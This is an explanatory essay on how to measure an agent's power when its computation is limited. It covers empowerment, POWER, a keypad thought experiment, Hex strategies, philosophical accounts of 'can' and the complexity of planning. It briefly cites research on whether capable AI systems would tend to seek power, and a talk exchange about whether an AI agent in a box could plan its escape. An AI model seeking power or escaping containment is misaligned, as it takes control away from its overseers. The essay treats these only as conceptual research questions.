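# What a computationally bounded agent can do, and how to measure its power

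## Two measures of power and the plan nobody can find

A computationally bounded agent has limited time, memory and processing for working out what to do. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a chess program. Every real agent has these limits, but much of the mathematics of choice leaves them out. It describes what the best course of action would achieve, but not how much computation it would take to find.

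That idealisation is harmless for many purposes, but it causes problems when the aim is to measure power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with nearly everything. Roboticists and researchers who study animal behaviour have wanted such a measure to serve as a general-purpose drive that keeps a creature out of dead ends without a designer having to specify what is good in each situation. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have wanted one to study whether capable systems would tend to gather power whatever their goals. Two measures from this work are empowerment and POWER (the capitals are part of the name). Both count outcomes towards an agent's power even when the agent could bring them about only by a plan it has no hope of finding.

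### Agents, states and policies

Both measures are usually set in a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step choice. An MDP has a set of states, each a full description of a situation the agent may be in, and a set of actions. It also has a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

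A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to bring about an outcome, such as "left, left, forward, push". A reward function represents the agent's goals by giving each state a number for how good it is to be there. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay, so an agent with γ near 0 cares about the next moment and one with γ near 1 cares about the long run. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average, and the optimal value is the value of the best policy. A finite MDP always has a best policy, but that doesn't mean anyone could find it.

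### Empowerment

Empowerment dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, looked for a single quantity behind several familiar kinds of striving: chimpanzees seek status, people seek money, and players of Othello try to keep many moves available. Their answer comes from the theory of communication. A sender picks a signal, a channel passes it on, perhaps garbled, and a receiver sees what arrives. The mutual information between signal and reception is the number of bits that the receiver learns, on average, about which signal the sender picked. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of picking signals can achieve. Klyubin and his co-authors treat the agent's actions as the signal and its own later observation as the reception:

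Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

The empowerment of a state s is the largest number of bits that the later observation S′ can provide about the action sequence A, across all the ways an agent starting in s could choose A at random. An agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same observation has zero empowerment, while one that can reliably produce two results it can tell apart has one bit.

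In a deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one outcome, the formula for empowerment simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable observations the agent can reach. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the derivation. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the observation minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. In a deterministic world the remaining uncertainty is zero, so maximizing mutual information means maximizing the uncertainty about the observation. That uncertainty is greatest when every reachable observation is equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number.

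On an open grid, an agent that can move one cell at a time or stand still can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, which gives 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits. If the grid has a box that the agent can push and perceive, the five-step figure rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent controls the box's position as well as its own. If the agent cannot perceive the box, the figure is 5.93 bits everywhere.

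Klyubin and colleagues said explicitly that they were measuring what an agent could do in principle, which may differ from what it does. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two as "potential" and "effective" empowerment. Effective empowerment is the information that passes from actions to outcomes under the policy the agent actually follows. Their example is a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A robot seeking high potential empowerment goes to the top and stays there, because that is where it has the most routes to choose from, while one seeking high effective empowerment comes down by different routes.

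### POWER

POWER measures the same broad idea in terms of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, begin with the philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP the optimal value for a reward function expresses how well an agent could do by that goal, so the average of the optimal value over many reward functions expresses how well it could do in general. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) puts this first approximation as the expected value of the optimal policy when the rewards are uncertain. Two corrections turn it into the final definition:

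POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The measure starts with the optimal value V* from state s under a randomly drawn reward function R. It subtracts the reward for being in s now, which the agent can't control, and averages the result over draws of R. It then rescales the average so that an agent with a long horizon doesn't get a huge score merely for adding up more steps. The result is a reward per step, a weighted average over the future.

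POWER is easy to calculate when each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent stays forever whatever it does, has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two states and remain in either has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. In general, n random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the highest point lies n gaps up, so the best of n draws averages n/(n + 1). With no discounting (γ = 1), the steps on the way to a final state don't affect POWER, and the formula applies to any state from which the agent can reach n states and stay in any of them.

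POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If the distribution contains only the goal of being in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Much of the work by Turner and colleagues therefore shows which comparisons hold for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. They also prefer POWER to empowerment for technical reasons. Empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon, and in one of their small examples it alternates forever, depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

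The two measures are related, though. Ji and colleagues prove that in finite worlds, high potential empowerment guarantees a certain ability to adapt to an unknown reward function, provided that the distribution of rewards favours no direction over another. The guarantee fails for lopsided distributions and in continuous worlds.

### The maximum over everything the agent could do

For a bounded agent, these differences matter less than the maximum that both definitions take. Empowerment is maximized over all ways of choosing action sequences, and POWER over all policies. Salge and colleagues explicitly assume that whatever selects the actions is free to do so, unconstrained by any behaviour strategy. Both measures therefore treat a sequence that a toddler would stumble on the same as one that a genius would need a thousand years to work out.

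Turner and his co-authors noticed this problem themselves. They point out that some policy has the reader of their paper buying a winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They build a formal version of the problem with 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions and two crossroads. At the first crossroads, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. At the second, one action leads to one final state, one to another, and all the rest to a third. With uniformly distributed rewards and no discounting, POWER is 2/3 at the first crossroads and 3/4 at the second. An agent that has to learn by trial and error will soon discover both options at the first crossroads, but in all likelihood it will never discover more than one at the second.

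Turner's other example comes from a talk published on LessWrong, a discussion forum where he writes as TurnTrout. A dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. He argued that your average optimal value is still high, because human brains are not secure systems and there is probably some series of strange twitches that would incapacitate everyone who sees it. Every optimal policy would start with those twitches. Nobody knows whether they exist, and one commenter found the idea plausible but hesitated to call it probable. If they do exist, the measure counts them and rates you as powerful, which anyone facing the soldiers would dispute. Turner attributed this mismatch to the opportunities not being "cognitively accessible".

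Ben Pace, in the audience, replied that a lot depended on this notion. He didn't have a good sense of how to define which solutions a human can find, and still less for the various kinds of AI. Turner suggested giving the agent a limited history to learn from, or making it stop searching after a certain time, but said he had no clean answer yet. Rob Miles asked whether an agent in a box already has the power available outside if a good escape plan exists and the agent can think of it. Turner called this the big issue with treating power as optimal value. If someone can't work out how to escape and a passer-by lets them out, we would ordinarily say they have gained a lot of power, but optimal value already assumed they would escape.

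The maximum is a sound upper bound on what an agent might do, but it is a mistake to read it as a description of a particular agent. Turner and his co-authors chose optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents, and they warn that learned policies are rarely optimal. Both research traditions have since looked for lower estimates, for example by defining POWER for agents that do not act optimally and by limiting the bandwidth of the channel in empowerment.

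The calculation also hides how much searching the agent would have to do. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) explains that computing exact empowerment means listing every possible action sequence and working out where each leads. Each further step multiplies the length of the list by the number of available actions. Whoever computes the measure has therefore already done, on a model of the world, the search that the agent would have to do in the world itself. An agent would not want to copy the maximising behaviour either. According to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the behaviour that maximises a closely related formula is typically close to random, has no real use and is hard to find.

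### The keypad example

A small invented building can serve as the same test for every method. An agent must go left or right and cannot come back. On the left, it must enter one of four rooms with open doors. On the right are a lobby, which is always open, and sixteen locked rooms, each with its own six-digit code. The correct code opens a room, and the agent stays in the lobby if it enters a wrong one. The agent remains wherever it ends up and can see where it is.

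In version one, nobody has posted the codes. In version two, each locked room has a label showing the product of a six-digit prime and a seven-digit prime, which is a number of twelve or thirteen digits. The agent knows that the six-digit prime is the code.

The results for an unbounded agent follow directly from the number of places on each side, which is four on the left and seventeen on the right (sixteen rooms and the lobby). The POWER calculation uses independent uniform rewards on all the places, including the lobby, and no discounting.

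| Side | Places within reach | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, four open doors | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Right, with all sixteen codes | 17 | log₂ 17 = 4.09 bits | 17/18 = 0.94 |
| Right, with no code | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits | 1/2 = 0.50 |

Both measures rank the right side above the left in both versions. They would give the same figures if a caretaker chalked each code on its door, because the codes work the same way whether or not anybody knows them. But an agent that cannot come up with a code can reach only the lobby on the right side, so the last line of the table applies to it.

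The two versions illustrate different reasons an agent can fail to find a plan. In version one, the agent is ignorant: its information does not determine which codes work, so no amount of thinking would reveal them. A random entry has a 16 in a million chance of opening some room. In version two, the obstacle is computational difficulty. Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, so the label determines the code, but the agent still has to work it out. The lottery belongs with version one. The soldiers example combines both obstacles, since the prisoner lacks the facts about their brains and any way to compute with them.

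Information theory can handle ignorance by itself. Salge and colleagues describe a "context-free" empowerment for an agent that does not know which state the world is in, which averages over the possible states before taking the maximum. In version one, if every assignment of codes is equally likely, each code has the same tiny chance of opening each room. The outcome then reveals nothing about which code the agent entered, and the right side drops to practically zero bits for a single entry. This change makes no difference in version two, because the agent can read the labels and the labels determine the codes, so the figure returns to 4.09. The formula for mutual information accounts for what the evidence determines but has no term for the work needed to extract it.

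### A vocabulary for difficulty

Computational complexity theory studies that labour, classifying problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. The usual reference computer is the Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, by following a finite table of rules. It is clumsy, but it can do whatever an ordinary computer can without an exponential increase in the number of steps, which makes it a fair standard for counting them.

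One measure is how fast the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the length of its input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square. It takes exponential time if each extra symbol multiplies the number of steps by some factor, such as two. For an input of 60 symbols, the square is 3,600, while 2 to the power 60 is more than a billion billion.

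The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* compares two ancient procedures. Euclid's algorithm, which can determine whether two numbers share a divisor, needs at most about five divisions for each decimal digit. Trial division finds a number's factors by trying smaller numbers one after another, and in its simplest form it takes ten times as long with each additional digit.

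P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, and complexity theorists use it as the standard for what is practical. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a machine can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence. Whether a number has a divisor below a certain size is an NP problem, because a single division can check any proposed divisor. Version two of the keypad example is similar, since testing a code against a label is trivial but finding the code takes a search. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nearly all specialists expect that some NP problems are not in P, but the encyclopedia lists the proof among the field's open problems.

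PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, since a machine can try each possible piece of evidence in turn, reusing the same memory. A typical PSPACE problem is deciding whether a player can force a win in a game of limited length, where a good move has to work against every possible reply. EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, contains PSPACE and includes chess on an n by n board. P is provably smaller than EXP.

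These classes describe how the work of solving a family of problems grows as the instances get larger. They do not sort every family neatly. Factoring has methods that take well short of exponential time but no known polynomial-time method on an ordinary computer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* suggest that such problems might count as borderline. A class also does not determine what a given agent can do with a given instance on a given budget, meaning the time, computation, memory or number of attempts it has. There are 68,906 six-digit primes. A laptop can try all of them on a label in well under a second, while a person with a pencil and a list of primes, doing one division a minute without sleep, might need 48 days.

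## Deciding what "can" should mean

Suppose someone looks at the right side of the keypad building and remarks that the agent can get into room 7. The remark could mean any of four things:

- a plan exists, in that some sequence of keypresses would open the door;
- the agent knows that a plan exists;
- the agent knows which plan works;
- the agent would probably succeed if it tried.

All of these are true for the four open doors on the left, so we don't have to choose between them. On the right, some are true and others are false, and in version two the answer also depends on the agent and how much time it has.

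| Meaning of "can get into room 7" | Version one, no codes posted | Version two, laptop | Version two, person with a pencil and one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan exists | True | True | True |
| Knows that a plan exists | True | True | True |
| Knows which plan works | False | True, once it has done the divisions | False |
| Would probably succeed if it tried | False (1 in a million) | True | False (about 1 in 1,130) |

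The last figure assumes that every six-digit prime is equally likely to be the code. At one division a minute, the person can test 60 of the 68,906 candidates in an hour and then has to guess. Their chance of success passes one half after about 24 days. Empowerment and POWER both use the weakest sense of "can", that a plan exists, so they give the same figures for all three columns.

### Hex, where a winning strategy exists but few people have one

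The board game Hex shows how much harder it can be to find a plan that works than to know that one exists. Two players, Red and Blue, take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells with n cells on each side. Each player owns two opposite sides and wins by joining them with an unbroken chain of their stones.

The first player can always win at Hex. *Infinite Hex is a draw* (Hamkins and Leonessi, 2022) sketches the standard proof, which begins by showing that a full board always has exactly one winner. There can't be two, because a red chain from side to side cuts Blue's sides off from each other. A walk along the edges between cells shows that there must be one. The walk starts at a corner and keeps red on its left and blue on its right. Each junction brings one new cell, whose colour determines which way to turn, so the walk never gets stuck and can only end at one of the other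 three corners. Whichever corner it reaches, the cells along one side of the walk contain a winning chain.

If a two-player game has no hidden information and always ends after a limited number of moves with a winner, one of the players has a winning strategy, as Zermelo proved in 1913. Suppose the second player had one in Hex. The first player could then steal it. She imagines that her opponent has already placed a stone somewhere, and from then on replies as the second player's strategy would, with the colours swapped and the board reflected. If her opponent later plays on the imagined cell, she imagines a stone somewhere else. She wins the imaginary game, and she also wins the real one, where her opponent has one stone fewer, because an extra stone never hurts its owner in Hex. But the two players can't both have winning strategies, so the second player has none and the first player must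 have one.

The proof doesn't give any moves of the winning strategy. On a 3 by 3 board you don't need the proof, because *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza, 2026) describes a complete strategy that fits in two sentences. The first player takes the centre, which leaves a pair of empty cells linking it to each of that player's sides. Whenever the opponent takes one cell of a pair, the first player takes the other.

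Finding winning moves takes rapidly more work as the board grows, and researchers have done it partly by hand and partly with computers. Fabiano and Hayward (2020), in *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune*, reported that researchers knew every winning opening move on boards up to 9 by 9 and four winning openings on the 10 by 10 board, but no explicit strategy for boards of every size. For the 11 by 11 board, Henderson and Hayward described a winning strategy for a player who starts with two stones instead of one, and *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (2025) gives another for the same head start. Casco and colleagues wrote in 2026 that explicit strategies still exist only for relatively small boards. They don't find this surprising, because deciding who wins from an arbitrary position is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

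So the first player on an 11 by 11 board can know for certain that a winning strategy exists without having one. The player lacks only the computation to find it, since both players see the whole board and the rules determine which moves win.

### Kenny's cards and Lizzie's buttons

On a standard account in philosophy and linguistics, "Jo can swim" is true if Jo's swimming is compatible with the relevant facts, such as her build and the water in front of her. This resembles the sense of "can" in which a plan exists. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) argue in *Agentive Modals* that compatibility is too weak. Their example is Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard but announces that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. A bullseye is compatible with everything about Susie and the board, but few people would rely on her to hit one if it decided the match.

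Anthony Kenny had raised a more formal objection in 1976. If it is possible that one of two things will happen, then at least one of them is possible, but ability doesn't seem to work like that. Leo is about to draw from a shuffled pack that lies face down. He can draw a card, and every card is red or black, so he can draw a card that is either red or black. Yet he doesn't seem to have the ability to draw a red card or the ability to draw a black one, because he can't choose the colour. Kenny concluded that ability isn't a kind of possibility.

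Information theory gives the same result as Kenny's account here. Suppose Leo's actions are the positions in the pack that he might draw from. If he doesn't know the order of the cards, his choice carries zero bits about the colour. Context-free empowerment, which averages over the orders the pack might be in, would be zero. Ordinary empowerment, calculated for the actual order, would be one bit, as if Leo knew that order.

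An old alternative is that being able to do something means that you would succeed if you tried. This explains why Susie's boast sounds wrong, but it has trouble with other cases. Larry has such a phobia of red sweets that nothing could induce him to take one. Perhaps he would get one if he tried, but he isn't able to. A skilled golfer tries an easy shot onto the green, and a freak gust blows the ball off course. He may still have been able to make the shot, although he tried and failed.

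Mandelkern and colleagues therefore combine the two ideas. On their account, an agent can do something if there is a practically available action that, if tried, would lead the agent to succeed. The golfer was able to make the shot because he could have aimed to the right of the tree. Which actions are practically available depends on the context. As a rule of thumb, an action has to be one the agent could reasonably choose with the goal in mind, which normally requires knowing that the action is a way to reach the goal.

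They have two answers to Kenny. The first is that it may be indeterminate whether Leo can draw a red card, and indeterminate whether he can draw a black one, yet determinately true that he can do one or the other. The second distinguishes what Leo can do on a particular occasion from what he can do in general. He may be able to draw a red or a black card in most normal situations without being able to draw red in most of them or black in most of them. The second answer seems safer, but it doesn't help with a single draw. For that they have to rely on indeterminacy, which won't persuade someone who finds it plainly false that Leo can draw a red card.

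The requirement that the agent should know what works comes from a case that Timothy Williamson suggested. Lizzie may press one of a hundred buttons. Exactly one wins a prize, and she has no idea which. Arguably she can win, because she can press any of the buttons, including the winning one. But suppose the buttons are in the cockpit of a falling plane, one of them turns on the autopilot, and Lizzie answers the crew's call for help with "I can!" The crew would have good reason to be angry when they found out that she was guessing.

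Lizzie's situation is the same as version one of the keypad example, with a hundred buttons instead of a million codes. Mandelkern and colleagues distinguish two readings of the claim that she can win. On the subjective reading, which they take to be the default, only what Lizzie knows about her situation counts, and the claim isn't determinately true. On the objective reading, all the facts count, so a bystander could truthfully say that she can win and just has to press button seven. Empowerment and POWER correspond to the objective reading.

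Even on the objective reading, not everyone can do everything. In another example, the darts are slightly heavier than usual and neither player knows it. An expert can hit the bullseye because he only has to allow for the weight, but Susie can't because knowing the weight wouldn't improve her aim. Knowing the facts is no substitute for skill, including skill at calculation.

In version two, the person with the pencil knows an action that would open room 7, which is to find the six-digit factor of the label and enter it. If they tried this with an hour to spend, they would almost certainly fail, so on this account they can't open the door, but the laptop can. This result depends on which actions count as available. If reading the label counted as knowing the code, entering that particular number would also be available, and the person could open the door, since they can press six keys.

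### One strategy for every situation the agent cannot rule out

Logicians distinguish precisely between knowing that a strategy exists and knowing which one works. They start by requiring strategies to be uniform, which means prescribing the same action in any two situations that the agent can't tell apart. Without this restriction, "open room 7 by entering whatever its code is" would count as a strategy for someone who has never seen the code.

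Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge* (2007), worked out a logic that can express both kinds of knowledge. The difference lies in the order of two phrases:

- The agent knows that a strategy exists if, for every situation it can't rule out, some uniform strategy succeeds in that situation.
- The agent knows which strategy works if some uniform strategy succeeds in every situation it can't rule out.

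They call the second kind constructive knowledge, as mathematicians call a proof constructive when it produces the object it proves exists. In version one, the agent can't rule out any of a million possible codes for room 7. For each code, the strategy of entering that code would work, but no single entry works for all million. The agent knows that a working strategy exists but not which one it is. The logic gives this correct result without using probability.

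In version two, the agent reads the label, and every situation it can't rule out then has the same code, because a number has only one set of prime factors. One entry works in all of them, so the agent has constructive knowledge of how to open the door before it has done any arithmetic. The same is true in Hex. Nothing is hidden, so there is only one situation the player can't rule out, and a strategy that wins in it wins in all of them. The definition therefore implies that anyone who moves first on an empty 11 by 11 board knows how to win.

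Uniformity restricts what a strategy may depend on, but it doesn't limit how much work the strategy takes. In this kind of logic, a strategy is a table that pairs situations with actions, and no one has to compute its entries. Some later logics also bound the strategy's complexity.

### Feasibility as the chance of success

Political philosophers took up a similar question for practical reasons. A theory of justice is of little use if it requires the impossible, but a reform must be more than merely possible before it makes sense to demand it. Brennan and Southwood, in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (2007), proposed that an action is feasible for an agent if the agent has a reasonable chance of succeeding, given that it tries. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), use two tests. The first is a yes-or-no test that excludes whatever would break the laws of logic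 or nature. The second grades whatever remains by its chance of success given that someone tries, which softer constraints such as institutions and culture can raise or lower.

For measuring power, a chance of success has a clear advantage over a yes or no because it can be averaged over goals. An agent can also have a high chance of success without knowing which plan works. If 99 of Lizzie's 100 buttons won the prize, she still wouldn't know of any particular button that it wins, but most people would say that she can win. An agent can also know how to do something without being able to do it. Boylan, in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, discusses an example from Stanley and Williamson in which an injured pianist still knows how to play but has lost the ability.

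Larry's phobia is still a problem for this definition. A government might have an excellent chance of passing a reform if it tried, yet consist of people who could never bring themselves to try. Measures of power mostly avoid this problem because they are based on what an agent would achieve if it had a given goal, and an agent with that goal will try.

The more serious difficulty is saying what the agent tries to do. Lizzie's chance of winning is 1 in 100 if she tries to win, but 1 if she tries to press button seven. Similarly, the person in version two has a chance of almost 1 if they try to enter the six digits that happen to be correct. The definition gives useful answers only if "trying" means pursuing the goal as the agent understands it, using the methods it has.

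It also needs a limit on effort, since the person with the pencil has almost no chance at first but is certain to succeed after 48 days. So feasibility has to be stated for a given agent, budget and reliability. Room 7 is feasible for the laptop in one second with near-certainty, and for the person in 24 days with a reliability of about one half. In version one it isn't feasible for either at any useful reliability, however long they compute.

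### Ignorance, difficulty and logical omniscience

With unlimited time to think, an agent could work out a code that is hard to compute, but not one that its information doesn't determine. Telling the agent the code solves both problems, which may be why people say "it doesn't know the code" in either case.

Standard probability theory has the same limitation as the logic of uniform strategies. Its rules give every logical truth a probability of 1, and they forbid giving a statement a higher probability than anything that follows from it. Take a smaller version of the label, with the number 1,591 on the door and the smaller of its two prime factors as the code. The code is 37, since 37 × 43 = 1,591. Any other code would contradict the label, so given the label, 37 has a probability of exactly 1. An agent whose beliefs follow the rules is certain of the code as soon as it has read the label,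 and the same is true for labels of thirteen digits or thirteen thousand. Such an agent would have no use for a calculator, because no calculation could change what it believes. In version one, by contrast, the theory works well and gives each code a probability of one in a million.

The usual formal accounts of knowledge have this feature too, and philosophers call it the problem of logical omniscience. In the standard model, an agent knows whatever is true in every possible world it can't rule out. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, point out that such an agent knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. If someone asks you whether 43 × 37 is 1,591, you can probably say yes without much trouble, but you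 probably can't answer as easily if they ask for the prime factors of 1,591. The two answers contain the same information, so it's hard to say whether you know it.

Aaronson suggests considering whether you know how to answer a question, rather than whether you know single facts. Each question belongs to an infinite family of similar ones, and you know the answer if you have a method that can answer any question in the family in a reasonable time. You have a fast method for multiplying but none for factoring, which resolves the puzzle about 1,591. On this view, you may also fail to know the factors of a large number because no fast method exists, rather than because nobody has told you about one.

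Aaronson raises three objections to his own suggestion. First, it moves the problem to knowledge of methods, since someone might have a method without realising that it applies. Second, it doesn't determine which family a question belongs to. Whether 432,150 is composite is a hard question if the family is large numbers in general, but a trivial one if the family is numbers ending in 0. Third, theorems about infinite families don't strictly apply to a single case. Perfect chess on the ordinary board would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which no one could carry out, but the theory counts it as "efficient" because the number is fixed. He concludes that complexity theory hasn't come close to solving the problem in general.

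A measure of power only has to determine whether a certain agent, using certain methods, would find a plan for a certain goal in the time it has. This doesn't require a general theory of knowledge. Algorithmic knowledge, one of the four remedies that Halpern and Pucella compare, comes close to what is needed. It defines what an agent knows as what the agent's own algorithm can work out. By that definition, the laptop knows the code to room 7 after a fraction of a second, while the person doesn't know it after an hour. The drawback is that the answer depends on the details of the algorithm, which an outsider may not be able to see.

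### Reasons to leave difficulty out of power

Some philosophers would resist putting any of this into a definition of power. Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), separates ability, which is what you could do in suitable conditions, from "ableness", which is what you can do in your actual conditions. Poor people have the ability to eat caviar, since they can chew and swallow it, but they aren't able to because they can't afford it. By analogy, the agent outside room 7 has the ability to press any six keys, and its lack of a code is part of its circumstances.

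This works for version one, where the code is something the agent might be given, like money. It doesn't work for version two, where the agent already has the label but lacks the capacity to do tens of thousands of divisions in the time available. That is a fact about the agent itself, so on Morriss's own distinction it counts against the agent's ability. In any case, a measure meant to keep a creature out of dead ends has to be about ableness, because the creature will have to act in the conditions it is in.

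Another argument comes from the philosophy of freedom. A prisoner whose door is unlocked is free to leave, even if he believes it's locked and never tries the handle. Telling him the truth would end his ignorance without removing any obstacle, because there was none. If ignorance doesn't take away freedom, perhaps it doesn't take away power either. The argument is convincing about freedom, at least when freedom means that nobody is stopping you, but it doesn't settle what the prisoner is likely to achieve. The example is also easy, since he only needs to push a door, which he would do at once if he had any reason to. However much the agent in version one wanted to get into room 7, it would still fail 999,999 times in a million.

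A third argument comes from the distinction between power and luck. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) examines definitions by the political theorists Brian Barry and Keith Dowding. Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying raises that probability. In his account, you have more power the more opposition you can overcome in this way. Dowding defines power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in what other people want. Someone might infer that an agent who happens to know the code is merely lucky, and that a measure of power should ignore such accidents.

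The definitions don't support that inference. Both depend on how likely you are to succeed when you act, and Dowding's varies only other people's preferences, keeping the agent's knowledge and speed at arithmetic fixed. If nobody opens the door for it, the agent has no chance of getting into room 7 without trying. Trying raises the chance to one in a million in version one and to near-certainty for the laptop in version two, so Barry's decisiveness already takes the difficulty into account.

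Lukes and Haglund have a different complaint, that calling something luck can hide the people responsible for it. Dowding describes capitalists as "systematically lucky" because the way society is arranged gives them what they want without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund reply that a recurring advantage isn't chance, and that political choices keep it in place. They add that powerful people also influence what others believe and what information they receive. If a landlord keeps the codes secret from some tenants but not others, it would be odd to call the difference luck.

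Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, questions whether power has to involve trying. He takes its core to be the capacity to obtain what one might want, and tests for it by asking whether an outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. A mafia godfather whose henchmen anticipate his wishes passes this test without doing anything, and he seems more powerful than a rival who has to give orders. In the keypad building, an agent with a devoted caretaker who opens whichever door it seems to want would have power over all sixteen rooms in both versions, without knowing a code or doing a division. An agent without a caretaker has to find the codes itself, so the test gives the same results as the chance of success given trying.

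## Working out how hard a plan is to find

An agent with no one to help it has to find its own plan. To work out how hard that is, we first have to state the search as a computational problem, with an input and a question. The input describes the agent's starting situation, the actions it can take and its goal. *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, a study of how much time and memory planning algorithms need, lists three common questions: whether a plan exists, what the shortest plan is, and which plan has the lowest total weight when each action is given a weight.

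Complexity theory measures work relative to the length of the input, so how hard a plan is to find depends on how the world is described. The same world can be described in a few lines or in a table with billions of rows. The same search can therefore look easy when the input is the table but hopeless when it is the few lines.

### A map of states or a list of rules

A row of 20 lights, each on or off, has 1,048,576 possible states. One way to describe it is to list every state and where each action leads from it. Finding a plan is then like finding a route on a map. The agent marks the starting state, then every state one action away, then every state two actions away, and so on until it reaches the goal. It never has to explore a state twice, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the size of the list.

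Chance events don't change this much. Standard methods find the best policy for an MDP in polynomial time, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis noted in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). They also proved that these problems are among the hardest in P, so spreading the work over many processors probably wouldn't speed it up dramatically.

The other way to describe the lights is to write down the rules. STRIPS, a planning notation from the early 1970s, describes a state by a set of yes-or-no facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which are the facts it makes true or false. Twenty lights need only 20 facts and a similar number of actions. Each extra light adds a line or two to the rules but doubles the size of the map, and 60 lights have more than a billion billion states. Helmert (2009) explains in his lecture *Computational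 complexity of classical planning* that planning takes polynomial time in the size of the map, but that the algorithms he had taught up to then didn't run in polynomial time in the size of the task description.

A short list of rules can also require a very long plan. Suppose 20 lights are all off and the goal is to have them all on. Each light's switch works only if that light is off and all the lights to its left are on, and pressing it turns that light on and all those to its left off. The lights then count upwards in binary, and the agent needs 1,048,575 presses. The agent never has to choose between switches, because only one works at any moment, but with 60 lights and one press a second it would need about 37 billion years. A budget therefore has to limit actions as well as computation.

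In general, planning is computationally hard. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that determining whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. Bylander (1991) had already shown in *Complexity Results for Planning* that this is true even if every action has just two preconditions and two postconditions.

Planning drops to NP-complete if actions can make facts true but never false. Facts then stay true once achieved, so the agent never needs more steps than there are facts, and a plan that short is quick to check. Researchers still don't know exactly how hard planning is when every action has one precondition and one effect. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) say in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* that it is at least as hard as anything in NP, but that nobody has established whether it belongs to NP.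 They are investigating whether every solvable problem of this kind has a short plan.

### Rules that imitate a computer

Planning is hard because a list of rules can simulate a computer. The proof uses a reduction, which turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If the reduction from problem A to problem B is quick, a fast method for B gives a fast method for A.

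Any problem in PSPACE can be turned into a planning problem. By definition, some Turing machine solves it on a tape whose length is polynomial in the size of the input. The planning problem describes the machine with facts such as "cell 5 holds a 1", "the head is at cell 5" and "the machine is in state 3". It has an action for every line of the machine's table at every cell. If a machine in state 3 that reads a 1 writes a 0, moves right and goes into state 4, the action for cell 5 has the three facts above as its preconditions. It makes them false, and it makes "cell 5 holds a 0", "the head is at cell 6" and "the machine is in state 4" true. The goal is for the machine to be in the state that means "yes".

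The only action possible at each moment is the one the machine would perform next, so a plan exists exactly when the machine answers "yes". With 100 cells and 20 lines in the table, the description has about 2,000 actions, but the machine could run for more than 2 to the power 100 steps. A planner that could always tell quickly whether the goal was reachable could also determine the result of any computation that fits on the tape without running it. Hardly anyone expects such a planner to exist.

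Planning is no harder than PSPACE, though. To test whether one state leads to another within 1,024 steps, a machine can try every state as a halfway point, test each half the same way, and erase the intermediate results between tests. This takes an enormous amount of time but very little memory.

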